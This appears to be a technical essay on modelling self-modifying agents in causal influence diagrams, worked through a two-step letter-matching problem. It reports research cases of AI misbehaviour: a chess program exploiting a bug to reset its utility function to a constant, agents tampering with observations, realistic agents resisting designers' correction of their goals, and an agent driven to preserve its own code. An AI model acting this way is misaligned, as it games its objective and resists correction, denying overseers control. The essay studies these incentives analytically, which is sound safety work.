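# Representing Self-Modifying Agents in Causal Influence Diagrams with Several Decisions

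## Decision graphs, policies and self-modification

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. Its nodes stand for the agent's choices, the things it cannot choose, and the quantities it tries to maximize. Its arrows show what affects what and what the agent knows when it chooses. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what a system would gain by learning or influencing something, often from the graph alone, without assigning numerical values.

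Causal influence diagrams normally omit the agent's policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions. Most problems don't require it. But the omission matters when an agent can modify itself, as a program with write access to its own source code can, because a decision it makes now can change the policy it uses for later ones. Representing such an agent requires extra nodes, and their number and size grow with each further decision.

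Influence diagrams come from decision analysis. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates their invention to the mid-1970s and describes them as a replacement for decision trees. Later authors usually cite Howard and Matheson's 1984 chapter, *Influence diagrams*. The diagrams are smaller than trees, which need new branches for every choice and every observed chance event and so grow exponentially. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal article of the same title, 2003) extends influence diagrams to several agents. In its example of landowners who build one after another along a new road, the diagram grows in proportion to the number of plots, while the tree grows exponentially. Decision analysts still use influence diagrams, and *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence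 diagrams* (2026) starts from the same kinds of node.

In the older literature, the arrows in an influence diagram did not have to be causal. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) made them causal in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* so that they could analyse what an AI system has reason to observe or control. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013) had already used the phrase "causal influence diagram", but the work on AI incentives builds on the 2019 version.

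### Nodes, arrows and decision rules

Everitt and colleagues introduce the formalism with the example of a machine-learning system that recommends a calorie intake to someone who wants to be fit. The best intake depends on how active the person is, but the system cannot measure activity and receives only the step count from a fitness tracker.

That problem has four nodes. Physical activity and step count are *chance nodes*, random variables that the agent does not set. The recommended intake is a *decision node*. Fitness is a *utility node*, whose value is a real number. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent tries to maximise their expected sum. Arrows run from activity to step count, from activity to fitness, from intake to fitness, and from step count to intake.

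This last arrow has a different meaning from the other three. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means that the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when making the decision. The absence of a link from activity to intake means that the system has to decide without knowing how active the person is. The arrows may not form a loop, so no agent can observe the consequences of a decision before making it.

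A graph alone gives only structure. To calculate with it, the modeller lists the possible values of each node. For each chance and utility node, the modeller also supplies a probability distribution over its values for every combination of values of its *parents*, the nodes with arrows into it. For each decision node, the modeller lists only the possible actions, and the agent supplies a *decision rule*. Koller and Milch define this as a function that maps each combination of values of the decision's parents to a probability distribution over the available actions. An example is "Recommend 2,500 calories above 10,000 steps and 2,000 otherwise". A *policy* is an agent's set of decision rules, one for each of its decisions.

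Put the modeller's distributions and the agent's policy π together and every node has a distribution. The probability of any complete outcome w is then a product,

P(w | π) = ∏ P(x | parents of x) × ∏ π(d | parents of d),

where the first product runs over the chance and utility nodes and the second over the decisions. The expected utility of the policy is the average, under this distribution, of the sum of the utility nodes. An optimal policy is one that makes this average as large as possible.

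With several decisions, the modeller must also decide what the agent remembers. Some authors assume that it never forgets, so every later decision can depend on all earlier observations and actions, even if the graph has no arrows for them. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a more flexible convention, in which the agent remembers something when making a decision only if the graph has an arrow from it to that decision. The diagrams below use the same convention.

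The causal reading lets us ask about *interventions*, in which someone sets a variable from outside the system. An intervention, usually written do(X = x), replaces whatever normally determines X with a constant, so it affects only nodes downstream of X. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) distinguishes this from learning that X = x. For example, a reading of 20,000 steps on the tracker is normally evidence that the person was active. If somebody produced that number by shaking the tracker on the sofa, the recommendation changes, and fitness may change with it, but activity does not. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) also defines a *soft intervention*, which replaces the function that determines X with another function of the same inputs.

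### The matching problem

A small problem with two decisions is enough to show where self-modification is missing. The problem used here and the figures derived from it are new, though the problem only doubles a one-step example from van Merwijk and colleagues.

At step 1 the world produces a letter O1, which is a or b with equal chance. The agent sees O1 and names a letter X1. It earns a payoff U1 of 1 if the two letters match and 0 if they differ. Step 2 works the same way, with a fresh letter O2, an action X2 and a payoff U2. The graph has six nodes and six arrows. O1 has an information link to X1, and both O1 and X1 have arrows into U1. The second step repeats this pattern, and no arrow connects the two steps.

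If the agent does not randomise, it has four possible rules at each step.

| Rule | Names on seeing a | Names on seeing b | Expected utility of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | a | b | 1 |
| Invert | b | a | 0 |
| Always a | a | a | 1/2 |
| Always b | b | b | 1/2 |

Randomising does not help. Let p be the probability that the agent names a after seeing a, and q the probability that it names b after seeing b. The expected value of the step is (p + q)/2, which reaches 1 only when the agent follows the copy rule, with p and q both equal to 1.

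A policy is a pair of rules, one for each step, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 deterministic policies. Since the steps do not interact, a policy's value is the sum of its two rules' values. Copying at both steps earns 2, more than any other policy. An agent that could not see the letters would earn only 1/2 per step, or 1 in total, so the observations are worth 1.

### The rules have no node

The rule "Copy" does not appear in this graph. X2 is the letter the agent names on the day, while the rule specifies which letter the agent would name in either case, including the case that does not occur.

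Everitt and colleagues deliberately give no distributions for decision nodes because, on their account, the decisions come from outside the model. *Agent Incentives* also states that a decision node has no function until the agent selects one. Because nothing in the model depends on how the agent decides, an analyst can add or delete an information link without changing any numbers in the model, then compare the best policy before and after. Much of the theory of incentives relies on such comparisons.

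Koller and Milch note that a decision rule has the same form as the distribution attached to a chance node, so once the agent has settled on a rule, the decision node becomes a chance node. The rule is then part of the model as the probability table for X2. Arrows run only between nodes, so even with the policy fixed, no arrow can point to the rule.

In a modified version of this example, the agent can also throw a switch when it names a letter at step 1. The switch rewires the agent so that it inverts whatever it sees at step 2. An agent that copies at step 1 and throws the switch earns 1 and then 0, for a total of 1. It would have earned 2 if it had left the switch alone. The modeller has to decide how to draw the switch in the diagram.

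A modeller might draw an arrow from X1 to X2 because the first action affects the second. But X2 is a decision node, so the arrow is an information link, which means that the agent remembers at step 2 whether it threw the switch. The agent can still pick any rule, so it picks copy in both cases and gets a utility of 1. The diagram therefore gives a best total of 2 whether or not the agent throws the switch, even though throwing it loses half the available utility.

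The modeller could instead draw an arrow from X1 to U2 and set the second payoff to 0 whenever the agent has thrown the switch. This gives the correct total, but it still allows the agent to name the correct letter at step 2 and get nothing for it, whereas the rewired agent names the wrong letter. The graph would therefore give wrong predictions of X2 and of any further consequence that depends on it.

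An analyst can replace the rule at X2 by hand, which is a soft intervention. But that change comes from outside the graph, so nothing that happens at X1 can cause it, whereas the switch is supposed to be made at X1. To represent the switch, the graph needs an arrow from X1 to a *rule node*, a node whose value is the rule in force at step 2.

None of this can arise with a single decision. The agent chooses its only rule, observes O1, applies the rule and acts. By the time the action has any effect, the rule has already been used, and anything the action changes is a chance or utility node, which can receive arrows in the ordinary way. With two decisions, the agent chooses both rules at the start but acts at step 1 before using the second. Maximising over the pair assumes that nothing happens to the second rule in between. With n decisions, the same assumption applies to n − 1 of the rules,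 all except the first.

The difficulty does not arise in much of the basic theory, which covers one decision at a time. *Agent Incentives* considers only that case and notes that it is adequate for supervised learning, for one-off choices with some side information, and for choosing a whole policy at once (which collapses many decisions into one). *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a progress report by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, lists extending the incentive concepts to multiple decisions as future work. The 2022 paper by van Merwijk and colleagues has since provided a complete graphical test for the value of information with several decisions, but the test also assumes that the agent is free to choose every decision rule.

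### What counts as self-modification

*Self-modification* means that an agent's earlier action changes the decision rule it will use later, or the objective behind that rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the most careful formal account, without using diagrams. At each step, the agent's action consists of an ordinary action on its environment and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that names its current policy every time does not modify itself.

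Actions refer to policies by name because they could not contain every policy. A policy is a function whose outputs are actions, so if every action could contain an arbitrary policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies must therefore be unnamed, and the agent cannot switch to those.

In the second version in the same paper, the agent's action sets its next *utility function*, which measures how good a history is, and the later policy follows from that function. The example is a chess program that plays by submitting text strings. It finds a bug in the interface and submits a command that resets its utility function to return 1 whatever happens. From then on, its goal is met perfectly however it plays.

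Everitt and colleagues also distinguish two forecasts of what such an agent will do. The "realistic" forecast uses the policy in force at each step, while the "ignorant" forecast uses the initial policy throughout, as though modifications had no effect. A standard influence diagram gives the ignorant forecast for an agent that can rewrite itself. In the matching problem, the agent that copies and throws the switch has a realistic total of 1 and an ignorant total of 2, the same total that the diagram with the extra information link gave.

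The definition excludes some things that look like self-modification, such as learning. A program that improves at a game by trial and error responds differently to the same position in its thousandth game than in its first, but the 2016 paper treats it as following a single policy throughout. That policy takes the whole history as input, so it gives different outputs as the history grows. Information links are enough to represent learning in a diagram, because only the policy's input changes, but they are not enough to represent a change to the policy itself.

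The model lets the agent make any nameable change at any time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) adopts the same model and justifies this freedom on the grounds that its concern is the worst case, and a worst-case guarantee for an unlimited self-modifier also covers a limited one. Real systems have far less freedom, which makes them easier to model, since every rule the agent could switch to adds a value to a rule node.

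### Why anyone studied it

Interest in self-modification came partly from the hope of building better problem solvers. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The proof must show that making the change now is better than leaving the code as it is, which includes the chance of finding a better change later. The machine therefore does not simply accept the first small improvement it finds. It must also reject any improvement it cannot prove useful, and Schmidhuber concedes that some environments would prevent it from ever proving one.

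The other source was a worry that Steve Omohundro described in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system will want to improve itself and keep its goals, because a change to itself affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps for the rest of the system's existence, and a slightly altered goal does damage for just as long, as judged by the system's current goal. His example is an agent that loves books and acquires, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, the goal of burning them. The later agent might be very successful by its own standards, but the present agent makes the choice and would try to prevent the change.

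The same happens in a version of the matching problem where the switch at step 1 makes the agent value mismatches at step 2. The later agent would then invert and count the mismatch as a full point. The agent at step 1 counts matches, so it expects a total of 1 if it throws the switch and 2 if it does not, and it leaves the switch alone.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. First, a utility function might refer to its own stored representation, for instance by rewarding the time during which that representation is zero. Second, storing the function might take so many resources that the agent gains by deleting parts of it. Third, an agent in a conflict might gain by visibly adding to its goals a desire to retaliate even when that leaves it worse off, because this makes its threats credible. He called the first case obscure and the second unlikely, and found the third, which he credited to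 Carl Shulman, more interesting. The third case requires only that someone else can see the change and react to it, so it can arise even when the agent's original goal is not unusual.

The argument was informal, and it assumed that the agent foresees what a modification will do and judges the result by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that, in their model, the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's way of valuing the future meets both parts of this assumption. An agent that fails to foresee the effects may modify itself carelessly, and one that scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then has a reason to install one that is easy to satisfy, as the chess program did. Whether a system meets the condition depends on how its designers built it, so a modeller can't assume that it will preserve its goals.

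## Deciding whether self-modification has to be in the model

Most of the things an agent's action can change don't need a rule node. For each decision except the last, a modeller can list everything the action might change, then mark any decision rule the agent will use later and any objective behind such a rule. Everything else goes into the diagram as ordinary arrows into chance and utility nodes.

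Some changes are easy to mistake for self-modification. Suppose a chess program tampers with the software that reports the state of the board, so that the report always shows a win. This changes what the program observes but not its goal or how it chooses moves, so a chance node for the report is enough. Everitt and colleagues point out that their 2016 results on self-modification do not cover this kind of tampering. Learning does not count as self-modification either. *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* similarly counts a learning system as the designer of a new agent only when the system writes the new agent's code.

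For each marked entry, the modeller asks whether the change could alter expected utility. If the agent has the same expected utility with and without the option, and behaves the same way later, the modeller can leave the option out of the diagram.

### Two cases in the matching problem

Suppose the agent in the matching problem can install a rule for step 2 when it names its letter at step 1, and that installing a rule subtracts 0.1 from its total payoff. The payoff at step 1 does not depend on what the agent installs, so only the value of step 2 matters.

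In the first case, the later self is free to choose its own rule and still has the goal of making the letters match. If the agent doesn't modify it, the later self copies, and step 2 is worth 1. Installing "copy" produces the same behaviour but is worth 0.9, installing "always a" is worth 0.4, and installing "invert" is worth −0.1. Self-modification doesn't improve on leaving the later self alone, so the modeller can omit it. This holds for other numbers too, because a free later self with the same goal picks the best rule on the list, and installing a rule from that list earlier can at most do equally well, even before subtracting the penalty for installing it.

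In the second case, a fault between the steps changes the later rule to "invert" with probability 0.2, unless the agent locks the rule at step 1, which subtracts the same 0.1 from its total. Leaving the rule unlocked is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, while locking it is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent should lock it. The original diagram gives a best total of 2 for the two steps, but the true best is 1.9, which the agent gets by locking the rule, an action the original diagram doesn't contain.

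More generally, let p be the probability of the fault, v the value of the rule it produces, and c the value lost by locking. Locking is better when p(1 − v) > c. If the fault produced "always a" instead of "invert", v would be 1/2, and locking and not locking would both be worth 0.9. A modeller therefore needs to know what the rule might turn into as well as how likely that change is.

Having a later self that is free to choose and shares the agent's goal is not quite enough to justify leaving self-modification out of the model, because the later self might know less. Suppose that O2 always equals O1, but at step 2 the agent sees neither letter and remembers nothing. A free later self can only guess, which is worth 1/2. The agent at step 1 has seen the letter, so it can install "always a" after an a and "always b" after a b, which is worth 0.9. The installed rule carries information about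 the letter to step 2, and the diagram has no arrow for this.

In all these cases, the agent at step 1 foresees what the later rule will do and judges it by its current goal. The 2016 model describes in general what happens when an agent does this and when it doesn't.

### Actions that name a policy

The model derives from two 2011 papers by Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and a companion paper on self-modification and mortality, which made an agent's code part of its output. In the version with full modification, each action includes an ordinary action and a description of the agent's next code. The environment then returns the code that will actually run, which may differ from the code described. To value an action, the agent adds the utility of the next step to the value of what the returned code would do afterward.

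Everitt and colleagues simplify this by letting only the agent change itself. At step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a *percept* eₜ, which is whatever the environment sends back. The action pairs a world action with the name of a policy:

aₜ = (world action, pₜ₊₁).

A fixed function ι maps names to policies, so πₜ₊₁ = ι(pₜ₊₁) is the policy the agent follows at the next step. A natural choice of names is the set of all computer programs, with ι as the interpreter that runs them. If there is only one name, the agent can't modify itself and the model reduces to the standard one.

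Some policies must lack names, but Everitt and colleagues prove that the best policy can still have one. They take the best policy for an ordinary agent with the same world actions, add a new name for it, and have it select that name at every step. Adding the name enlarges the set of actions, but the resulting policy is still optimal in the larger set.

In the version where the agent sets its next utility function, uₜ₊₁, it has almost as much choice as when it names a policy directly. Any ordinary policy is optimal for a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action is the one that policy would take, and 0 otherwise.

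The theorems also assume *modification-independence*, which means that the agent's utility functions and its beliefs about the next percept may depend on past world actions and percepts, but not on which policies or utility functions it installed. Modification itself therefore brings no penalty or reward, and the environment can react to it only through the behaviour that follows. The installation penalty of 0.1 breaks this assumption, but only by making modification less attractive. The violation is more serious when other agents can read the rule, because they can react to the rule itself.

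LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent is offered a reward larger than anything it could otherwise obtain, on condition that it makes itself unable to take any further action except a default one. An agent that maximises utility accepts. In the matching problem, a payment of 0.8 for installing "always a" would make step 2 worth 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.2, compared with 1 for leaving the later self free. If the agent is mistaken about the offer and receives no payment, it ends up with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the list includes a payment like this, the model has to include the modification, even if the later self would otherwise have been free and well-intentioned.

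### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues fix what actions do, then compare three agents that value those actions differently. The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ, the *discount factor*, is also between 0 and 1. The largest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ).

In the table below, h is the history after the action and the next percept, π is the policy under evaluation, V(h, π) is the value of continuing from h with π, and E is the expectation over the next percept.

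| Agent | Value of action aₜ | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h, π)] | Encourages it | The agent cares only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ(h) + γV(h, π)] | Indifferent | The agent damages itself |
| Realistic | E[uₜ(h) + γV(h, πₜ₊₁)] | Discourages it | The agent resists changes by others |

The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have afterwards. The other two agents score the entire future with their current utility function, and differ only in whether they use the ignorant or the realistic forecast of their later actions. Ring and Orseau had already used the realistic valuation in 2011.

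An agent's *performance* is the discounted utility it can actually expect, measured by its initial utility function u₁. Everitt and colleagues assume for this purpose that u₁ captures what the designers want.

### What the theorems establish

For the hedonistic agent, the theorem is that it is optimal to always install a utility function that returns 1 in every situation. Every future step then scores 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest any policy can achieve. World actions don't affect this total, so the agent can choose them arbitrarily badly by the standard of u₁. The result holds even if the agent correctly forecasts its later actions, so foresight alone doesn't prevent this.

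The theorem holds even when the hedonistic agent gains nothing by modifying itself. In the matching problem without discounting, an agent that copies at both steps already scores 2. Installing the constant function at step 1 also scores 2, so the agent has no particular reason to modify itself. If it could not see the letters, it would expect to score only 1 by guessing, and installing the constant function would raise that to 2. A hedonistic agent therefore has more to gain from self-modification when the original task is harder.

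The theorem assumes modification-independence and that every named policy ignores the record of past modifications. Under these assumptions, the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install after one particular history. It ignores the successors when predicting the future, so it predicts the same future under both policies. The agent may therefore install a disastrous successor or leave itself alone, because its own calculation gives it no reason to prefer either.

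The realistic agent is the safe one. Suppose that beliefs and u₁ are modification-independent and that the initial policy is optimal under the realistic valuation. Then after every sequence of percepts, the policy in force takes an action that is as good, by u₁, as the one the initial policy would have taken. The proof goes step by step:

1. The initial policy acts optimally at the first step, by assumption.
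2. Suppose the policy at some later step acts optimally, but installs a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible next percept.
3. Beliefs in this model give every percept a positive probability, so installing that successor lowers expected utility compared with installing the initial policy.
4. An optimal action can't be worse than an available alternative, so the policy would not have installed that successor. The next policy must also act optimally.

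Together, these theorems support the 2016 paper's condition that self-modification is harmless when the agent anticipates its effects and judges them by its current utility function. The hedonistic agent doesn't use its current utility function, and the ignorant agent doesn't anticipate the effects. In both cases, "harmful" means that some policy the agent regards as optimal performs arbitrarily badly, so an ignorant agent could still choose a good policy by luck.

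Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave a weaker result, which assumed that an agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by it. According to Everitt and colleagues, this establishes only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is also true of ignorant agents. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. In the matching problem, when installation doesn't reduce utility, a realistic agent can install "copy" or install nothing. Hibbard's assumption requires it to install nothing, but the choice doesn't matter under the 2016 theorem because the agent copies either way.

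The most useful result for someone drawing a diagram may be a lemma in the paper's appendix. For any self-modifying policy, a record of which world action it ends up taking after each possible sequence of world actions and percepts is itself an ordinary policy. Under modification-independence, this ordinary policy produces the same distribution over what happens in the world and has the same realistic value. For instance, copying and then installing "invert" is equivalent to the ordinary policy "copy, then invert", one of the 16 in the original matching problem. Self-modification adds no new outcomes, so the best value in the diagram without rule nodes is still correct for a realistic agent. However, that diagram cannot represent a particular modification or be used to trace its effects.

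The guarantee holds only for actions the agent actually takes, so a successor may act badly after histories the agent would never have produced. An analyst who sets an earlier action by intervention can create such a history. The theorem also covers only changes the agent makes to itself, so it does not apply to the faulty rule in the second case above. For changes made from outside, Everitt and colleagues refer to *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), in which the environment computes the agent and can modify it.

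The possibility of outside changes to an agent's code can dominate what the agent does. Ring and Orseau consider a reinforcement learner (an agent that maximises a reward signal) that can program a device to alter its observations. The environment may replace the agent's code with a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets its observations to zero. While its code is intact, the optimal agent programs the device to show the maximum reward of 1. It therefore receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument about a special case, not a general theorem, but it illustrates the same point as the 0.8 and 0.9 in the matching problem, which is that an agent has reason to spend effort protecting its rule if the environment can change it.

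Everitt and colleagues list difficulties specific to realistic agents. If the designers made a mistake in u₁, the agent will resist correction. If the designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns what they value, the agent will want to replace itself with one that has stopped learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility as the agent currently estimates it.

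It is also unclear whether a real agent could anticipate its modifications as the theorem requires. The model assumes the agent has this knowledge, and the paper presenting the model names relaxing that assumption as an important next step. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines agents that approve a modification only after proving it safe. If such an agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, the agent can become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes, while reasoning that is too weak prevents it from approving obviously good ones.

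### Agents that make small mistakes

Besides perfect anticipation, the 2016 theorem assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak find in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that whether an almost perfect agent is almost as safe depends on what kind of imperfection it has.

They keep the modification-independence assumption and define four kinds of bounded agent. An *ε-optimiser* may choose actions whose expected discounted utility is up to ε below the best available. The other three optimise perfectly but with faulty knowledge. An *ε-misaligned* agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step. An *ε-ignorant* agent has beliefs in which the probability of any set of next percepts is wrong by up to ε. An *impatient* agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one,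 γ*.

The table gives their worst-case bounds. The numerical examples are calculated from these bounds with γ = 0.9 and, except for the impatient agent, ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10.

| Agent | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser, at step t | the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
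| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Impatient | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂ γ | 87 out of 100, if γ* = 0.99 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because ε is an amount of total utility for the optimiser, utility per step for the misaligned agent and a probability for the ignorant one. The important difference is that only the first bound grows with time. An agent with faulty knowledge but perfect optimisation never makes a modification it expects to be harmful, so it keeps acting on the same nearly correct knowledge. It can lose at most as much as an agent with the same faults and no ability to self-modify. That loss can still be large. The impatient agent in the example gives up most of the attainable value, with or without self-modification, because it can prefer a few good early steps to everything that comes later.

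The bound for the optimiser follows from discounting. Suppose the policy in force at step t is expected to lose δ from then on, compared with the starting policy in the same situation. Discounted to step 1, that loss is only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's total error at step 1 is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum possible loss.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. In their example, the agent earns 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0. Each policy installs the next, and all policies after a certain point play 0. With the numbers in the table, the agent plays perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing forever. Discounted to step 1, the lost reward is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, which is within the permitted error. The starting policy would have played 1 at step 67 if it had still been in force.

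The bound applies to the average loss, and the loss in a particular history can be much larger. For example, a modification might install a successor that behaves disastrously after a percept that occurs with probability 0.001. If that percept occurs, the agent loses 9, but the average loss is 0.009.

The comparison with agents that cannot self-modify depends on how an ε-optimiser is defined. Tětek and colleagues describe it as an agent whose error stays within ε in any situation it could get into, but their theorem on deterioration requires this only at the start. A fixed policy that met the requirement only at the start could also count to 66 and then give up, without self-modification. Self-modification lets a policy that would act well in every situation replace itself with one that would not.

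Their paper also corrects the 2016 theorem. With ε = 0, their method recovers the theorem only "almost surely", which allows exceptions with probability zero, and they write that counterexamples to the stronger original are easy to find. However, both papers define beliefs so that each of finitely many percepts always has a positive probability. No finite sequence of percepts therefore has probability zero, so the two versions should agree. The correction would matter in a model where the agent assigns some percepts zero probability.

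The reason for discounting determines how worrying the exponential growth is. Someone who cares less about later steps loses at most ε, judged by their own preferences. Tětek and colleagues are concerned with designers who care about the long term and add discounting only to make the calculation manageable. They also stress that these are worst cases and that an actual agent need not deteriorate this way. Their model has no human operators who could correct the agent, and it puts a strict limit on each error instead of treating errors as random.

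A causal influence diagram with finitely many decisions usually adds up its utilities without discounting. Tětek and colleagues leave the undiscounted finite case to future work, but their argument for the bound also applies there. If γ = 1, a later loss counts in full at step 1, so the expected loss at any later step can't exceed ε. In the matching problem, an agent with ε = 0.1 could install a rule that gives the correct letter 90% of the time, if installation carried no penalty, but it could not install "invert". If step 2 counted for only a tenth as much as step 1, "invert" would reduce expected utility by only 0.1, and the same agent could install it.

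A modeller therefore can't omit a modification merely because a perfect agent would never choose it. When installing a rule reduces utility by 0.1 and there is no discounting, an agent with ε = 0.1 may install "copy" even though its later self would have copied anyway. A diagram without a rule node would then predict the right letters but a utility 0.1 too high. With ε = 0.6, the agent may install "always a", which gives a utility of 0.4 instead of 1, and the same diagram would predict the wrong letter half the time.

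## Adding nodes for later decision rules

To include a modification in the diagram, the modeller adds a rule node for the decision rule used at the later decision. One arrow runs to the rule node from the action that can change the rule, and another runs from the rule node to the action that the rule governs.

There seems to be no published general method for building such diagrams, so the construction and counts below are new, though the parts have precedents. In their 2019 paper on causal influence diagrams, Everitt and colleagues discuss adding a decision's policy to the graph as an extra parent of that decision, so that an analyst can ask whether someone making a different decision would benefit from knowing that policy. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give every variable a similar extra parent, and a decision's extra parent is its decision rule. Neither construction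 has an arrow from an action to a rule, which self-modification requires.

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to put self-modification into an influence diagram or a causal game (the version with several agents). A few come close. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) has nodes for the mechanisms behind ordinary variables and lets functions set their values, but its subject is groups of agents. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method against multi-step reward hacking, uses causal influence diagrams with many actions but analyses each action separately, with a theorem about single decisions. Recent papers on self-modification use other tools, such as learning theory.

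### Two decisions

Take the matching problem with the switch that makes the agent invert at step 2. The modeller adds the switch in four steps:

1. Add a chance node R2 and list the rules that could be in force at step 2. With the switch there are two, "copy" and "invert".
2. Add the modification to the options at step 1. X1 used to be a letter, and it is now a letter together with a switch position, so it has four possible values instead of two.
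3. Draw an arrow from X1 to R2 and specify how the action sets the rule. Here R2 is "invert" if the agent throws the switch and "copy" if it doesn't.
4. Draw an arrow from R2 to X2, so that the second letter depends on the rule.

The graph now has seven nodes and eight arrows, up from six of each. It gives the correct total whether or not the agent throws the switch. It also predicts that a rewired agent will name the wrong letter, which the graph could not do with either of the arrows tried earlier.

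The table for R2 can assign probabilities to rules. In the example where a fault might change the later rule, R2 is "copy" with probability 0.8 and "invert" with probability 0.2 if the agent leaves the rule unlocked, and "copy" with probability 1 if the agent locks it. The 0.1 that the agent loses by locking does not depend on which rule is in force, so it goes into a separate utility node with an arrow from X1. The expected totals are 1.8 for leaving the rule unlocked and 1.9 for locking it, as before.

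A system that modifies itself can change several things, and it's easy to put the wrong one in the node. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) distinguishes a rule from the mechanism that can transform it and from the criterion that selects or evaluates the transformation. It also warns against treating a changed output as a changed rule. In the matching problem, the output is X2, the rule is the value of R2, and the mechanism is the table that gives R2 from X1. An agent that breaks the switch has changed the mechanism. The table itself is fixed, so the modeller represents the damage by giving R2 another parent, a node for whether the switch works. Changing the criterion changes the agent's objective, which needs its own nodes.

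The modeller still has to decide what type of node X2 is. If the rule fully determines the letter, X2 is no longer a decision node. If the later self still chooses, the rule has to act on the result of that choice.

### Computing the later action

In the *computed wiring*, as I'll call it, X2 becomes a chance node, which leaves X1 as the only decision. X2's value is whatever the rule in R2 gives for the letter in O2, so if R2 is "invert" and O2 is a, then X2 is b. The arrow from O2 to X2 remains, but it now represents an ordinary causal influence instead of an information link.

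The 2016 model from Everitt and colleagues has this structure, because every choice after the first follows from what the agent has installed. *Agent Incentives*, also by Everitt and colleagues, mentions an older technique that turns a problem with several decisions into one with a single decision by filling in policies for the later ones. The computed wiring resembles this technique, except that the filled-in policy depends on the first action.

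This wiring assumes that the later self can't reconsider. It also requires the modeller to specify what the agent will do if it doesn't modify itself, which an ordinary diagram doesn't require. In the switch example the default is "copy". If the default were "always a", step 2 would be worth 0.5 without a modification. The agent would then gain by installing "copy" even at a penalty of 0.1, which would leave it with 0.9.

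The diagram has one decision, so the theorems about single decisions apply to it. An analyst can also intervene on R2 directly to see what a different rule would do. But the diagram doesn't represent step 2 as a choice, so an analyst can't use it to ask what the agent would have preferred to do at that step, or whether it would have wanted to undo the modification.

The value of observing O2 also becomes harder to calculate. In the original diagram, the analyst deletes the information link from O2 to X2 and finds the best policy again. In the expanded diagram, deleting that link leaves the rule "copy" with nothing to copy. The analyst can get the same number by allowing only the rules that ignore the letter, "always a" and "always b". The best total then falls from 2 to 1.5, so seeing the second letter is worth 0.5. But this calculation changes the list of rules, and the usual graphical test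 for an information link no longer applies.

### Leaving the later action free

The alternative is to keep X2 as a decision and add an *override node*, A2, for the letter the agent actually names. A2 has arrows from X2, R2 and O2, and the arrow into U2 comes from A2 instead of X2. R2 also gets the value "free". When R2 is "free", A2 equals X2. Otherwise, A2 is the letter the installed rule gives for O2, whatever the later self chose.

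A causal influence diagram gives each decision one fixed list of actions, which an earlier outcome can't shorten, so the diagram can't give a rewired agent fewer options, though that would be more natural. Decision analysts have long had this problem with *asymmetric* decision problems. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (Qi, Zhang and Poole, 2013) gives the example of Joe, who is thinking of buying a used car. A mechanic will test the car's differential only if Joe has first had the transmission tested. In the influence diagram, the differential test is always on the list for the second decision, but if Joe chose a different first test, it gives "no result" with certainty. The unavailable option stays on the list and has no effect, and the override node treats the later self's letter in the same way.

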